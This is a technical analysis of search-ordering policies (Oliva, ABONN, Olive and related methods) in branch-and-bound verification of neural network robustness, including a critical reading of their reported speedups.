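Potentiality uses the suspect input only to check whether it is a real counterexample. Two spurious inputs with real margins of 0.01 and 5 count the same, even though the first nearly violates the property. The search has already computed these margins, so it could rank by them with almost no extra computation. In the split above, the real margin at the suspect input is 0.25 in the half with the loose bound and −0.25 in the half with the tight bound. Ranking by real margin therefore puts the tight half first, while ranking by p̂ puts it last. The real margin at x̂ minus p̂ also directly measures how loose the bound is at that point, which is 2 in the loose half and 0 in the tight half. Ranking by real margin would be less reliable if the verifier returned inputs from outside the sub-problem.

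For image classifiers, a search can also rank by label. The property divides into one question per wrong label, such as whether any image in the region can be mistaken for a dog, so a classifier with ten labels has nine questions. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, *Eager Falsification*, a 2021 paper by Guo and colleagues, treats these questions as separate sub-problems and orders them by affinity, a measure of similarity between labels. If the original image shows a cat, and cats have a higher affinity with dogs than with trucks, the verifier checks for confusion with dogs first.

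Affinity avoids the main weakness of p̂, because a loose relaxation can't affect how similar two labels are. But it is much coarser. It ranks only the nine alternative labels, and each may still need thousands of splits on neurons, which affinity doesn't help to prioritize. It also has no obvious equivalent for networks that don't classify. A verifier could use affinity to choose the label, then another ranking, such as p̂, to choose among the sub-problems for that label.

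Olive is meant for a network that has been changed slightly, for example by removing some weights or storing them with fewer digits. It takes its ranking from the search tree of an earlier run on the old network. That tree already contains a depth and a score for every sub-problem, so Olive can rank the sub-problems of the new network before computing any bounds for it. However, a small change in the weights can move the violation to another branch. In one example in the paper, the greedy version of Olive follows the old tree into the wrong branch and needs six calls to the approximate verifier. A version that also tries less promising branches finds the counterexample in four.

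## Search policies that use the score

Besides a ranking of sub-problems, the verifier needs a policy, which is a rule for how closely to follow the ranking. A greedy policy always picks the highest-ranked open sub-problem. ABONN and one version of Oliva sometimes pick a lower-ranked one, in case the ranking is wrong.

### Older search orders

The simplest policies ignore the score. A first-in, first-out queue works through the tree level by level. Depth-first search follows one branch until it is closed, then returns to the most recent alternative. It needs little memory because it leaves only one open sibling behind at each level. However, it depends heavily on its first few choices. If it enters a half of the original problem that contains no violation, it has to prove that entire half before it searches the other.

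Worst-bound-first search, which Bunel and colleagues used, splits the open sub-problem with the lowest verifier score first. This order suited their aim of finding the minimum margin. Their search stops when its upper and lower bounds on that minimum nearly meet. The lower bound is the smallest bound among all open sub-problems, so it can rise only when the search splits the sub-problem with that bound.

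That argument no longer applies when the verifier needs only the sign of the minimum. To prove a property, the verifier must then raise the score of every open sub-problem above zero, so starting with the lowest gains nothing. Counterexample potentiality gives a different reason to use nearly the same order, because a low score may indicate a violation and finding one violation ends the search.

Fukuda et al. and Zhang et al. both present first come, first served as existing practice and cite α,β-CROWN as a branch-and-bound tool, but neither paper shows that α,β-CROWN uses a queue. The baseline in the Oliva paper uses a queue and computes a sub-problem's bound only when that sub-problem reaches the front. ABONN and Oliva differ from worst-bound-first search by adding the depth term and ways to depart from the ranking.

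### Greedy Oliva

The greedy version of Oliva keeps the whole search tree and gives every sub-problem in it a value R, which starts out as its potentiality. If the first call to the approximate verifier doesn't settle the original problem, the search repeats four steps:

1. Start at the original problem.
2. As long as the current sub-problem already has two halves in the tree, move to the half with the higher R.
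3. On reaching a sub-problem without halves, split it on the neuron that the branching rule selects. Run the approximate verifier on both halves and set R for each to its potentiality.
4. Go back up to the original problem. On the way, set R for each sub-problem to the higher value of its two halves.

The search ends when R for the original problem becomes +∞, meaning a sub-problem contained a real counterexample, or −∞, meaning the verifier has proved every open sub-problem. Otherwise it runs until the time limit.

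These steps amount to best-first search. After step 4, the R of any sub-problem equals the highest potentiality among the open sub-problems below it, since taking the higher value of the two halves preserves this at every level. Step 2 therefore always reaches the open sub-problem with the highest potentiality in the tree. A sorted list of open sub-problems would give the same order, apart from ties.

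For example, suppose the halves of the original problem have potentialities of 0.50 and 0.46, and splitting the first half gives subproblems with potentialities of 0.44 and 0.41. R for the first half falls from 0.50 to 0.44, so the search moves to the second half in the next round.

In a large network, the verifier score decides almost every comparison, so greedy Oliva visits subproblems in nearly the same order as worst-bound-first search. The greedy policy therefore contributes mainly a new argument for using that existing order.

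### What exploration protects against

A greedy search can spend a long time in the wrong branch. A branch with a loose bound ranks high even if it contains no violation, and it keeps its rank until the search has tightened the bound on every part of it. Suppose the looseness comes from ten neurons, and the search has to split all ten in every part of the branch before the bounds are tight enough to lower its rank. That takes 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 splits, or 2,046 calls to the verifier. The search won't find a violation in the sibling branch until after those splits, even if the sibling ranks only slightly lower.

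Exploration means visiting lower-ranked branches on purpose. It slows the search when the ranking is right but saves time when the ranking is badly wrong. ABONN and the annealed version of Oliva differ mainly in when they explore.

### ABONN: a bonus for small branches

ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. It follows the same four steps as greedy Oliva, except that at each fork it moves to the half with the highest value of

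R + c·√( 2·ln|T(parent)| / |T(child)| ).

Here |T(child)| is the number of sub-problems in the tree from that half down, counting the half itself, and |T(parent)| is the same count for the sub-problem it came from. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as a branch grows relative to its sibling. The constant c sets the size of the bonus and defaults to 0.2. The rule, known as UCB1, comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

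Suppose a sub-problem has 21 sub-problems in its subtree, counting itself. Its stronger half has R = 0.48 and a subtree of 15, and its weaker half has R = 0.43 and a subtree of 5. The values are

- stronger half: 0.48 + 0.2·√(2·ln 21 / 15) = 0.48 + 0.13 = 0.61
- weaker half: 0.43 + 0.2·√(2·ln 21 / 5) = 0.43 + 0.22 = 0.65.

ABONN chooses the weaker branch, whereas greedy Oliva would choose the stronger one. If neither branch's R changes, ABONN splits two sub-problems in the weaker branch, which grows from 5 to 9 nodes, and then returns to the stronger branch.

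The bonus limits how long a misleading rank can delay the search. At λ = 0.5, the potentialities of two halves can differ by little more than 0.5, because depth contributes little in a large network. Once one half has grown to about 60 sub-problems while the other remains unsplit, the unsplit half's bonus is larger by about 0.5. The next time the search reaches that fork, it will split that half whatever the scores are. In the example with ten neurons, this happens long before the search has made all 2,046 calls.

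A proved branch has R = −∞, and no finite bonus can change that, so ABONN never returns to it.

ABONN scores a sub-problem with one call to the approximate verifier and passes the maximum score up the tree. Game programs usually play random games to the end from a position and average the results. Taking the maximum makes sense for verification because a single real counterexample proves the property false, and an average would hide one high-scoring sub-problem among many low-scoring ones.

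With c = 0 the bonus disappears and the policy becomes greedy. Fukuda and colleagues compared values of c in three tests. In two of them c = 0.2 performed best, and in the third it was slightly worse than c = 0. They conclude that potentiality guides the search well even without exploration, but that balancing it with exploration is better on average. These mixed results do not strongly support the claim that a balance is better.

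### Annealed Oliva: random choices that become rarer

The other version of Oliva borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method modelled on the slow cooling of metal. It keeps a number T, the temperature, which starts at 1. In each round the search multiplies T by 0.99, then walks down from the original problem as before. At every fork it computes

exp( −difference / T ),

where the difference is the higher R minus the lower R. With this probability it ignores the ranking and picks either half with equal chance. Otherwise it takes the stronger half. The weaker half therefore gets half of the probability in the formula, which is never more than 50%.

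The table gives the chance of taking the weaker half at a single fork:

| Rounds completed | Temperature | Difference of 0.05 | Difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 48% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 44% | 29% |
| 200 | 0.13 | 34% | 11% |
| 300 | 0.05 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.007 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If one half is already proved, the difference is infinite and the probability of choosing it is zero, so this policy also never selects a finished branch. Unlike ordinary annealing, which discards a solution when it moves to another, Oliva keeps every open sub-problem in the tree, so a bad choice wastes time but doesn't lose any sub-problems.

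At the start, the walk is close to random, and even a half whose R is lower by 0.5 has a 30% chance of being chosen. A purely random walk through an unfinished tree reaches a particular sub-problem at depth d with probability 1/2^d, so it mostly splits shallow sub-problems and grows a balanced tree. The early phase of annealed Oliva therefore resembles breadth-first search, which it is meant to improve on.

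The length of this phase depends on the number of rounds rather than elapsed time. Each round makes two calls to the verifier. In a run with time for only 50 calls, T falls no lower than 0.78, and the search never follows the ranking closely. In a run with 1,000 calls, the last rounds are almost greedy. The same settings produce different policies on small and large networks because each linear program takes longer to solve on a larger network. A schedule based on the share of the time limit used would avoid this.

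Annealing also explores only during the first 500 rounds. After that, the search is greedy at every fork, including new ones, so it can still get stuck because of a loose bound deep in the tree. ABONN's bonus applies at new forks throughout the run.

Zhang and colleagues tried cooling factors from 0.95 to 0.999 on their network with 6,244 ReLUs and compared the running times with greedy Oliva. The median speedup over greedy was above 1 for every factor. The mean speedup was above 1 at 0.999 but only 0.94 at the default of 0.99, which they attribute to a few problems where annealing did badly. They infer that slow cooling helps because it lets the search explore for longer before it narrows.

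The result at 0.999 also raises doubt about the ranking. At that rate, the temperature is still 0.61 after 500 rounds, and a half that trails by 0.05 still has a 46% chance of being chosen at each fork. If a search that chooses mostly at random does as well as one that always follows the ranking, the ranking may contribute little on this network. The mean could again depend on a few problems. The paper doesn't test Oliva with purely random choices, which would help settle the question.

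### What random restarts add

Greedy Oliva and ABONN are deterministic apart from ties, so running either again gives essentially the same search. Annealed Oliva takes a different path with each random seed, so a second run may find a violation that the first missed. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding a violation within the time limit, five independent runs have a 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, chance of finding at least one.

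Zhang and colleagues ran the annealed version five times on all their problems. In every run, it took between half and twice as long as the greedy version on most problems, so the random seed usually made little difference. The exceptions were harder problems on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, which the greedy version had trouble solving but some annealed runs solved in 100 to 600 seconds.

The researchers also compared Oliva with ABONN on 34 problems with known violations. Of the problems that took more than 300 seconds, repeated runs of Oliva solved many that ABONN did not. This comparison is biased towards Oliva, because several runs of up to 1,000 seconds each have more computing time than a single run of ABONN. One problem provides better evidence, because the researchers let ABONN continue beyond 1,000 seconds and it still found no counterexample, while repeated runs of Oliva found one.

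Restarts help only if there is a violation to find. If the property holds, each new run has to prove everything again, though much of that repetition is avoidable. In Oliva's algorithm, the branching rule depends only on the signs already fixed, so two runs that reach the same sub-problem will split it on the same neuron and get the same bounds. A verifier could therefore keep the tree from the previous run and raise the temperature again to make new random choices without losing any proofs.

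### Memory and batches

Oliva and ABONN compute their bounds with Gurobi on a CPU and choose a new sub-problem after every split. A verifier that bounds hundreds of sub-problems together on a GPU can't follow the ranking this closely, because it has to choose the whole batch at once. The natural compromise is to fill each batch with the highest-ranked open sub-problems.

When a verifier processes sub-problems in batches, the ranking has no effect until there are more open sub-problems than places in the batch. Xu and colleagues used a limit of 400 per batch. With that limit, if the verifier can't close any sub-problem early, the first nine batches contain 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 sub-problems, 511 in total, and every policy fills them in the same way. Many of the problems in Oliva's tests have trees of at most 1,000 sub-problems, so a verifier running on a GPU would finish them before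 the ranking had much influence.

ABONN's rule needs a further change for batches. It would have to choose 400 sub-problems before any new scores came back, and because the recorded branch sizes would stay the same, it would choose the same sub-problem 400 times. Increasing a branch's recorded size as soon as the rule selects it would spread out the choices, but would also send more of the batch to weaker branches than the original rule does.

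Memory also limits the search. Depth-first search has at most one more open sub-problem than the current depth, while a breadth-first search that proves nothing early has 4,096 at depth 12. A search that follows a ranking falls between the two, depending on how often it changes branches. Each sub-problem takes little memory if the verifier stores only the signs of the split neurons and a score. If it also stores the range of every neuron to avoid recomputing it, a network with 6,244 ReLUs needs about 50 kilobytes per sub-problem at four bytes per number. A million open sub-problems would then take 50 gigabytes. A GPU verifier that processes thousands of sub-problems per second can reach a million within minutes, and it may have to go deeper into a few branches just to limit the number of open sub-problems.

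### Reusing the ranking for a changed network

Olive uses the ranking for incremental verification, which reuses one network's search tree to check a slightly changed version of that network. Most of the changed networks in its tests came from pruning, which sets some weights to zero.

Ivan, a verifier that Ugare and colleagues published in 2023, reuses the leaves of the old tree, which are the sub-problems at which the earlier search stopped splitting. Together the leaves cover the whole input region, so Ivan can start with them. If there are L leaves, it skips the L − 1 sub-problems above them. When the new network needs the same splits, Ivan makes L calls to the approximate verifier instead of 2L − 1, which makes it almost twice as fast. On altered CIFAR-10 networks, its average speedups over a fresh breadth-first search were between 1.74 and 1.98, just below 2.

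Olive starts from the same leaves but orders them. The greedy version by Zhang and colleagues takes the deepest leaf first and breaks ties by taking the leaf with the lower verifier score. When a leaf needs further splits, its halves are deeper than any other open sub-problem, so the search finishes that branch before moving on. If the old network satisfied the property, all the old scores are positive, and a low score means that the verifier proved the leaf by a narrow margin. A small change in the weights could then be enough to cause a violation in that leaf.

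The balanced version of Olive considers only a few leaves at first. It adds another whenever the number under consideration is at most 1.2 times the square root of the number of sub-problems examined, which allows about 12 leaves after 100 sub-problems and 24 after 400. It uses ABONN's bonus rule to choose among these leaves and again at the forks below each one. Once Olive considers a leaf, it scores that leaf with the new network instead of the old one, so the search can abandon a misleading leaf.

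The tests covered 1,445 problems on 15 altered networks derived from five originals. The greedy version had a higher average speedup than Ivan on 14 of the 15 networks. On the altered CIFAR-10 networks, it was between 2.31 and 7.51 times as fast as a fresh search. The results for two of those networks at 3% pruning are identical for all three incremental verifiers, which may be a copying error. The greedy version's advantage over Ivan came from problems with violations. On true properties the two were about equal, since both must work through every leaf.

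Although Olive had higher speedups than Ivan, it solved fewer of the problems that the fresh search could not solve in 1,000 seconds. Over all 15 networks, Ivan solved 105 of these problems, greedy Olive 78 and balanced Olive 85. The paper does not explain this difference. A high average speedup can come from finding a few violations very early, while solving problems near the time limit depends more on the total amount of work.

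Exploration made little difference in these tests. On a sample of 375 problems, changing the bonus setting c from 0.2 to 0 or 0.4 hardly affected the results, and c = 1 was the worst setting.

The paper also compares depth and score as guides within the balanced version, using the same sample. On average, the variant it describes as using only the score was 7.67 times as fast as Ivan, and the one it describes as using only depth was 5.33 times as fast. But the listed settings contradict these descriptions. The paper's formula weights depth by σ, yet σ is 0 in the depth variant, which removes depth altogether, and 1 in the score variant. Either the labels or the settings are wrong, so the comparison can't show whether depth or score is the better guide.

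Reusing an earlier search abruptly stops helping when the network changes too much. With up to 3% of the weights pruned on two CIFAR-10 networks, Ivan and both versions of Olive were about two to three times as fast as a fresh search. At 7% pruning, all three verifiers were about 14 times slower than a fresh search on one network and 8 times slower on the other. At 12%, they were 50 and 33 times slower.

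A likely reason is that an incremental verifier has to prove every old leaf separately, even when the change makes the property easier to prove and a fresh search might need only one call. Most of the old trees had 100 to 500 sub-problems, or roughly 50 to 250 leaves. Running the approximate verifier once on the whole problem before loading the old tree would catch the easiest of these cases.

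## What a change of order can and cannot save

A better search order saves no work when the property is true, because the verifier has to bound the same sub-problems in any order. This assumes that the score and the choice of neuron for a sub-problem depend only on that sub-problem. When the property is false, the search stops at the first real counterexample, and a good order can reach it after a small fraction of the work.

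### True properties: one tree for every order

Define a set of sub-problems T by two rules:

- The original problem belongs to T.
- If a sub-problem belongs to T and its score is not positive, both of its halves belong to T.

Neither rule depends on the order of the search. The approximate verifier determines each score and the branching rule determines the halves, so T is the same for every search that uses the same verifier and branching rule.

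If the property is true, no real counterexample exists, and the search ends only when its list is empty. The list starts with the original problem, and the search adds both halves of each sub-problem that the verifier fails to prove, and nothing else. These are the members of T, so the search bounds each of them exactly once, whatever the order.

The two-neuron example shows this if its margin starts from 4 instead of 3, which makes the property true. With linear programs and a first split on x1 + x2, the scores are:

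| Sub-problem | Score |
|---|---|
| Original problem | −0.75 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.25 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −0.25 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0.75 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 0.75 |

The search can bound the half with score 1.25 before or after the two smallest sub-problems, but it always makes five calls.

Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Branch*, prove a similar result for infeasible mixed integer linear programs, in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and no assignment satisfies all the constraints. Searching for a counterexample to a true property is such a problem, with a 0-or-1 variable for the sign of each unstable neuron. They also define path-wise branching rules, which may use everything on the path from the original problem down to the current sub-problem, but nothing from other branches. The argument above covers these rules too, because the path to a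 sub-problem is the same whatever order the search visits sub-problems in. For the same reason, the argument still holds if the verifier starts from the parent's slopes or keeps the parent's bound when it is higher.

The argument also depends on a fixed threshold for closing a sub-problem, here a score of zero. In ordinary optimisation, the search discards any sub-problem that cannot beat the best solution found so far, so finding a good solution early can shrink the tree. For the same reason, a good order can reduce the work of a verifier that computes the exact minimum margin, even when the property is true.

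Zhang and colleagues use the same argument to claim that Oliva's order will not degrade performance when no counterexample exists. The premise holds for their algorithm as written, because the verifier and the branching rule receive only the signs already fixed. They add that choosing the next sub-problem takes almost no time compared with bounding it. On a GPU, however, two orders that compute the same number of bounds can take different amounts of time, because an order that keeps few sub-problems open may leave batches partly empty.

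Order can still affect the bound a verifier has proved when it runs out of time. *Optimization Bounds from the Branching Dual* (2019) shows that, with the choice of branching variable fixed, worst-bound-first search gives the tightest overall bound for a tree of a given size. In verification, this is the lower bound on the margin over the whole region, but the verdict after a timeout is still "unknown".

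### False properties: from a few calls to the whole tree

When the property is false, the search still bounds only members of T, but it may stop long before bounding them all. To reach a sub-problem at depth d, the search must bound the d sub-problems above it. Even a perfect order therefore needs d + 1 calls, or 2d + 1 if the verifier bounds both halves after every split, as ABONN and Oliva do.

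In a balanced tree with 1,023 sub-problems, a perfect order finds a violation at the deepest level in at most 19 calls, skipping at least 98% of the tree. In a completely lopsided tree with 1,001 sub-problems and its only violation at the bottom, even a perfect order needs 501 calls, or all 1,001 if the verifier always bounds both halves of a split.

A bad order can add as much search time as a good one saves, so a new order is guaranteed to do no harm only when the property is true.

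### When branches share information

Researchers have studied the same asymmetry in constraint satisfaction, which looks for values of variables that obey a set of rules. Smith and Sturdy explain in *Value Ordering for Finding All Solutions* that the order of values makes no difference to a proof that no solution exists if the search opens one branch per value and backtracks in order. The order can matter if the search tries values one at a time and draws conclusions from removing each failed value before it picks the next, because later branches then depend on earlier ones.

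Some neural network verifiers create a similar dependence. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, point out that ordinary branch and bound passes nothing from proved sub-problems to open ones. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN and turns proved sub-problems into cuts, which are extra linear constraints that every other sub-problem can use. Let z_i be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the verifier proves the property wherever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any violation must satisfy

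z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

In this form, the cut has no effect on the rest of the same tree. Every other open sub-problem split off from the proved one at one of these neurons, so it has the opposite sign there and already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to drop neurons that the proof did not need. If making neuron 3 inactive is enough to prove the property, the cut becomes z3 ≥ 1, which closes every sub-problem in which neuron 3 is inactive. The size of the tree then depends on how early the search finds this cut.

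BICCOS also searches many shallow trees for cuts before the main search begins. The argument still holds, because the main search starts with the same cuts whatever order it uses.

Other verifiers store this kind of information as logical clauses. In an example from *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the verifier NeuralSAT, a learned clause requires neuron 2 or neuron 3 to be active. Where neuron 2 is inactive, NeuralSAT sets neuron 3 to active without exploring the case where it is inactive. *PICID* (2025) derives clauses from the proof of a sub-problem and includes only the splits that the proof used. Leaving out unused splits makes a clause shorter, so it rules out more of the tree.

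*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that passes clauses from one verification problem to later, related ones. If the verifier loads these clauses at the start and adds none during the search, the tree for a true property is again the same whatever order the verifier explores it in.

When a verifier shares cuts and clauses from sub-problems it has already proved, the search order can reduce the work needed to prove a true property, but counterexample potentiality was not designed to do this. It sends the search to the sub-problems with the lowest scores, so a guided search might collect cuts and clauses later than a plain queue would.

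A branching rule can also use information from other branches. Pseudo-cost branching estimates the benefit of splitting on a variable from the results of earlier splits on it anywhere in the tree. Balcan and colleagues note that this popular rule is not path-wise. In *Value ordering for finding all solutions*, Mehta, O'Sullivan and Quesada (2011) found that when the choice of variable adapts during the search, the order of values can make a significant difference even to a proof that no solution exists.

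On one CIFAR-10 network, ABONN was faster than Fukuda and colleagues' breadth-first baseline on false properties and, unexpectedly, on true ones. They similarly infer that ABONN visited fewer sub-problems because its order led the branching rule to choose better neurons. But the rule in their algorithm uses only the signs already fixed, so the order can't influence it. Either the code gives the rule more information than the algorithm does, or the gain has another cause, such as a difference in implementation. Comparing the number of verifier calls would show which, but they compare running times.

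### A simple model of rare violations

The following model is an illustration and simplifies the search considerably. Suppose that a tree contains N sub-problems, that v of them would reveal a violation, and that the search examines them in random order without repeats. The expected number examined, including the one that reveals the violation, is

(N + 1) / (v + 1).

When all the sub-problems are listed in the order the search examines them, the v revealing ones divide the other N − v into v + 1 groups, some of which may be empty. In a random order, all the groups have the same expected size, (N − v)/(v + 1). The search examines the first group and then the first revealing sub-problem, so the expected number it examines is (N − v)/(v + 1) + 1, which equals the formula above. *The Probability Distribution for Draws Until First Success Without Replacement* (Ahlgren, 2014) gives a longer proof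 and also derives the variance.

The table uses N = 999. Its last column assumes a ranking that places every revealing sub-problem somewhere in the first 100, in random order.

| Revealing sub-problems | Expected number, random order | Standard deviation | Expected number, with the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 288 | 50.5 |
| 9 | 100 | 90 | 10.1 |
| 99 | 10 | 9 | 1.01 |

The ranking makes the search 9.9 times as fast in every row, but it saves about 450 calls in the first row and only 9 in the last. Guidance therefore matters most when violations are rare. Luck also matters most then, because a single violation is equally likely to appear at any position from 1 to 999, so one fast run is weak evidence that an order is good.

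Many verifiers look for easy violations before they start to split. The tool NNV, for example, first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs and starts its proof methods only if none violates the property (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). This removes many of the false properties with common violations, so those left for branch and bound should mostly be ones for which search order matters.

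A real search differs from the model in two ways. It can't examine a sub-problem until it has split everything above it, so even a perfect order needs several calls rather than one. Violations also tend to cluster, because neighbouring sub-problems can contain parts of the same violating area. Suppose all nine revealing sub-problems lie in the same half of a balanced tree, and a depth-first search picks its first half at random. It has a 50% chance of working through about 499 sub-problems in the wrong half first, so on average it examines at least 250 sub-problems, compared with 100 in the model.

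### What a speedup is worth on a mixed workload

The benefit to a user depends on the share of properties that are false. Suppose that each true property takes 600 seconds in any order, and that a guided order cuts the time for each false one from 300 seconds to 60. If q is the share of false properties, the mean time falls from 600 − 300q to 600 − 540q seconds:

| Share of false properties | Mean before | Mean after | Reduction |
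|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 540 s | 492 s | 9% |
| 50% | 450 s | 330 s | 27% |
| 80% | 360 s | 168 s | 53% |

The speedup on false properties is fivefold in every row. When a fifth of the properties are false, even an order that found every violation instantly would reduce the mean time by only 11%, because true properties account for 480 of the mean 540 seconds. Cutting the time for each true property by 10%, from 600 seconds, would save an average of 48 seconds per property across the whole workload, the same as the fivefold speedup on false properties. For this workload, tighter bounds or a better branching rule may be a better use of effort than a new order.

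Averaging the speedups of individual problems overstates the time saved, because it gives each problem equal weight, however long it takes. With a fifth of the properties false, the average speedup is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, but the whole workload finishes only 1.1 times as fast.

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems on the regular track and found 1,082 of them, or 42%, to be false. At that share, the mean time in the example would fall by 21%. But the competition's mix depends on how contributors built their benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues describe one set built to favour problems with counterexamples and another with exactly 50 true and 50 false properties. The share of false properties among solved problems also varies by tool, from about 32% for NNV to 51% for another entrant, CORA, partly because the tools solved different problems.

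For local robustness, the mix of true and false properties depends heavily on ε, since enlarging the region can turn a true property false but never the reverse. Zhang and colleagues chose ε separately for each image. They started at 8/255 of the pixel range, then lowered ε if the first call to the verifier found a violation or raised it if that call proved the property, until the problem needed splitting. Every problem therefore requires a search, which makes this a good test of search order, but the mix may not resemble any user's workload. An engineer debugging a new network may meet mostly false properties, while one certifying a finished network would expect mostly true ones. Both need separate running times for true and false properties to estimate their savings.

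## Measured speedups from guided ordering

On networks trained on CIFAR-10, ABONN and Oliva solved about three to four times as many problems as a breadth-first baseline. On smaller networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they solved roughly as many as the baseline. The experiments don't show clearly how much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from the ranking.

### The ABONN experiment

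Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 local robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The problems cover two fully connected MNIST networks, with 512 and 1,024 neurons, and three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks (base, deep and wide), with 4,852 to 6,756 neurons. ABONN and the baseline use the same approximate verifier and the same branching rule, DeepSplit, so in principle they differ only in search order. α,β-CROWN uses its own bounds and branching rule.

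| Network | Problems | Solved by baseline | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10 base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| All | 552 | 230 | 249 | 397 |

ABONN had its largest advantage on the base network, where it solved 79 more problems than the baseline. It solved slightly fewer than the baseline on both MNIST networks. On the smaller MNIST network, α,β-CROWN solved the most problems and averaged 20 seconds, compared with 248 for ABONN.

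Fukuda and colleagues give 24.7 as the largest speedup on CIFAR-10 in their abstract, but they describe speedups of around 20 to 80 in their results section.

### The Oliva experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on 690 problems with the same time limit. They used five networks of the same types, although they list 3,172 ReLUs for the base network. They also added NeuralSAT to the comparison. The results for annealed Oliva come from a single random run.

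| Network | Problems | Baseline | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Greedy Oliva | Annealed Oliva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |
| All | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 |

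They also counted how many problems each tool solved that another did not:

| Compared with greedy Oliva | Solved only by greedy Oliva | Solved only by the other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 271 | 8 |
| α,β-CROWN | 255 | 23 |
| NeuralSAT | 226 | 30 |
| Annealed Oliva | 40 | 11 |

Each tool missed some problems that another tool solved. Greedy Oliva and NeuralSAT together solved 569 problems, 30 more than greedy Oliva alone.

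### What the speedups measure

For each problem, the speedup is the baseline's time divided by Oliva's time, so a value below 1 means that Oliva was slower. The figures for greedy Oliva are:

| Network | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 0.11 | 1.04 | 2.49 | 22.02 |
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons | 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.38 | 5.84 |
| CIFAR-10 base | 1.07 | 6.93 | 13.73 | 80.97 |
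| CIFAR-10 deep | 1.01 | 2.80 | 5.37 | 54.23 |
| CIFAR-10 wide | 0.81 | 2.95 | 7.48 | 68.44 |
| All | 0.02 | 2.21 | 7.27 | 80.97 |

The annealed version has a similar median of 2.18 and a mean of 7.57.

These statistics appear to cover only the problems that Oliva solved. Weighting each network's mean by the number of problems greedy Oliva solved on it gives the overall mean of 7.27, and the same calculation for the annealed version gives 7.57. Greedy Oliva's figures therefore leave out the 151 problems it failed to solve, including the eight that the baseline solved. If every failure counted as 1,000 seconds, those 151 problems would have speedups of 1 or less, and the mean over all 690 would fall to about 5.9.

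By contrast, the time limit makes some of the reported speedups too low. The baseline failed on 271 of the 539 problems in these statistics, so its time on them can only be the time limit, and solving them would have taken longer. Zhang and colleagues report the largest speedups near the 1,000-second mark. A speedup of 81 there means that Oliva took about 12 seconds on a problem where the baseline nearly or actually ran out of time.

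The average times in the two papers are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say they record times for successful runs. Fukuda and colleagues don't say how they treat failures, but they must leave out at least some. The baseline failed on 75 of the 101 problems for the wide network, so counting each failure as 1,000 seconds would give an average of at least 743 seconds. The average they report is 706 seconds.

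An average over successful runs excludes the problems a tool failed to solve, so a tool that fails on hard problems can appear faster. On the larger MNIST network, annealed Oliva has the lowest average of all five tools, at 143 seconds, but it solved only 53 problems. The baseline averaged 195 seconds and solved 65.

Comparing total computing time avoids this problem. Assuming the averages cover only solved problems and each failure took the full 1,000 seconds, the baseline spent about 145 hours on the 690 problems and greedy Oliva about 70. That makes Oliva 2.1 times as fast on the whole set, compared with a mean speedup of 7.27 on individual problems. The same calculation for ABONN's 552 problems gives 115 hours for the baseline and 71 for ABONN, a speedup of 1.6.

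### False properties and true ones

Zhang and colleagues also report mean speedups separately for false and true properties. Each cell gives the greedy version first and the annealed version second:

| Network | False properties | True properties | False divided by true |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 neurons | 4.29 / 5.99 | 1.00 / 1.18 | 4.3 / 5.1 |
| MNIST, 1,024 neurons | 1.31 / 1.54 | 1.07 / 1.20 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
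| CIFAR-10 base | 3.07 / 5.32 | 1.40 / 1.50 | 2.2 / 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 deep | 2.86 / 4.05 | 1.38 / 1.46 | 2.1 / 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 wide | 1.36 / 1.96 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 1.6 / 2.3 |

The speedup is larger for false properties on every network, as it should be if the order leads the search to violations sooner.

But these means can't cover the same problems as the earlier table. On the base network, greedy Oliva has an overall mean of 13.73, while the means for false and true properties are 3.07 and 1.40. An overall mean can't be higher than the means of both its parts. Zhang and colleagues describe the false properties as those for which both the baseline and Oliva confirmed a counterexample, which would exclude every problem on which the baseline ran out of time. This table therefore probably understates the benefit of guidance, because it omits violations that the baseline couldn't find in time.

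The results for true properties are harder to explain. Changing only the order should give a speedup close to 1, but the speedup was about 1.4 or 1.5 on the base and deep networks.

ABONN showed the same unexpected gain on the deep network but not on the smaller MNIST network. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the gain to better choices of neurons.

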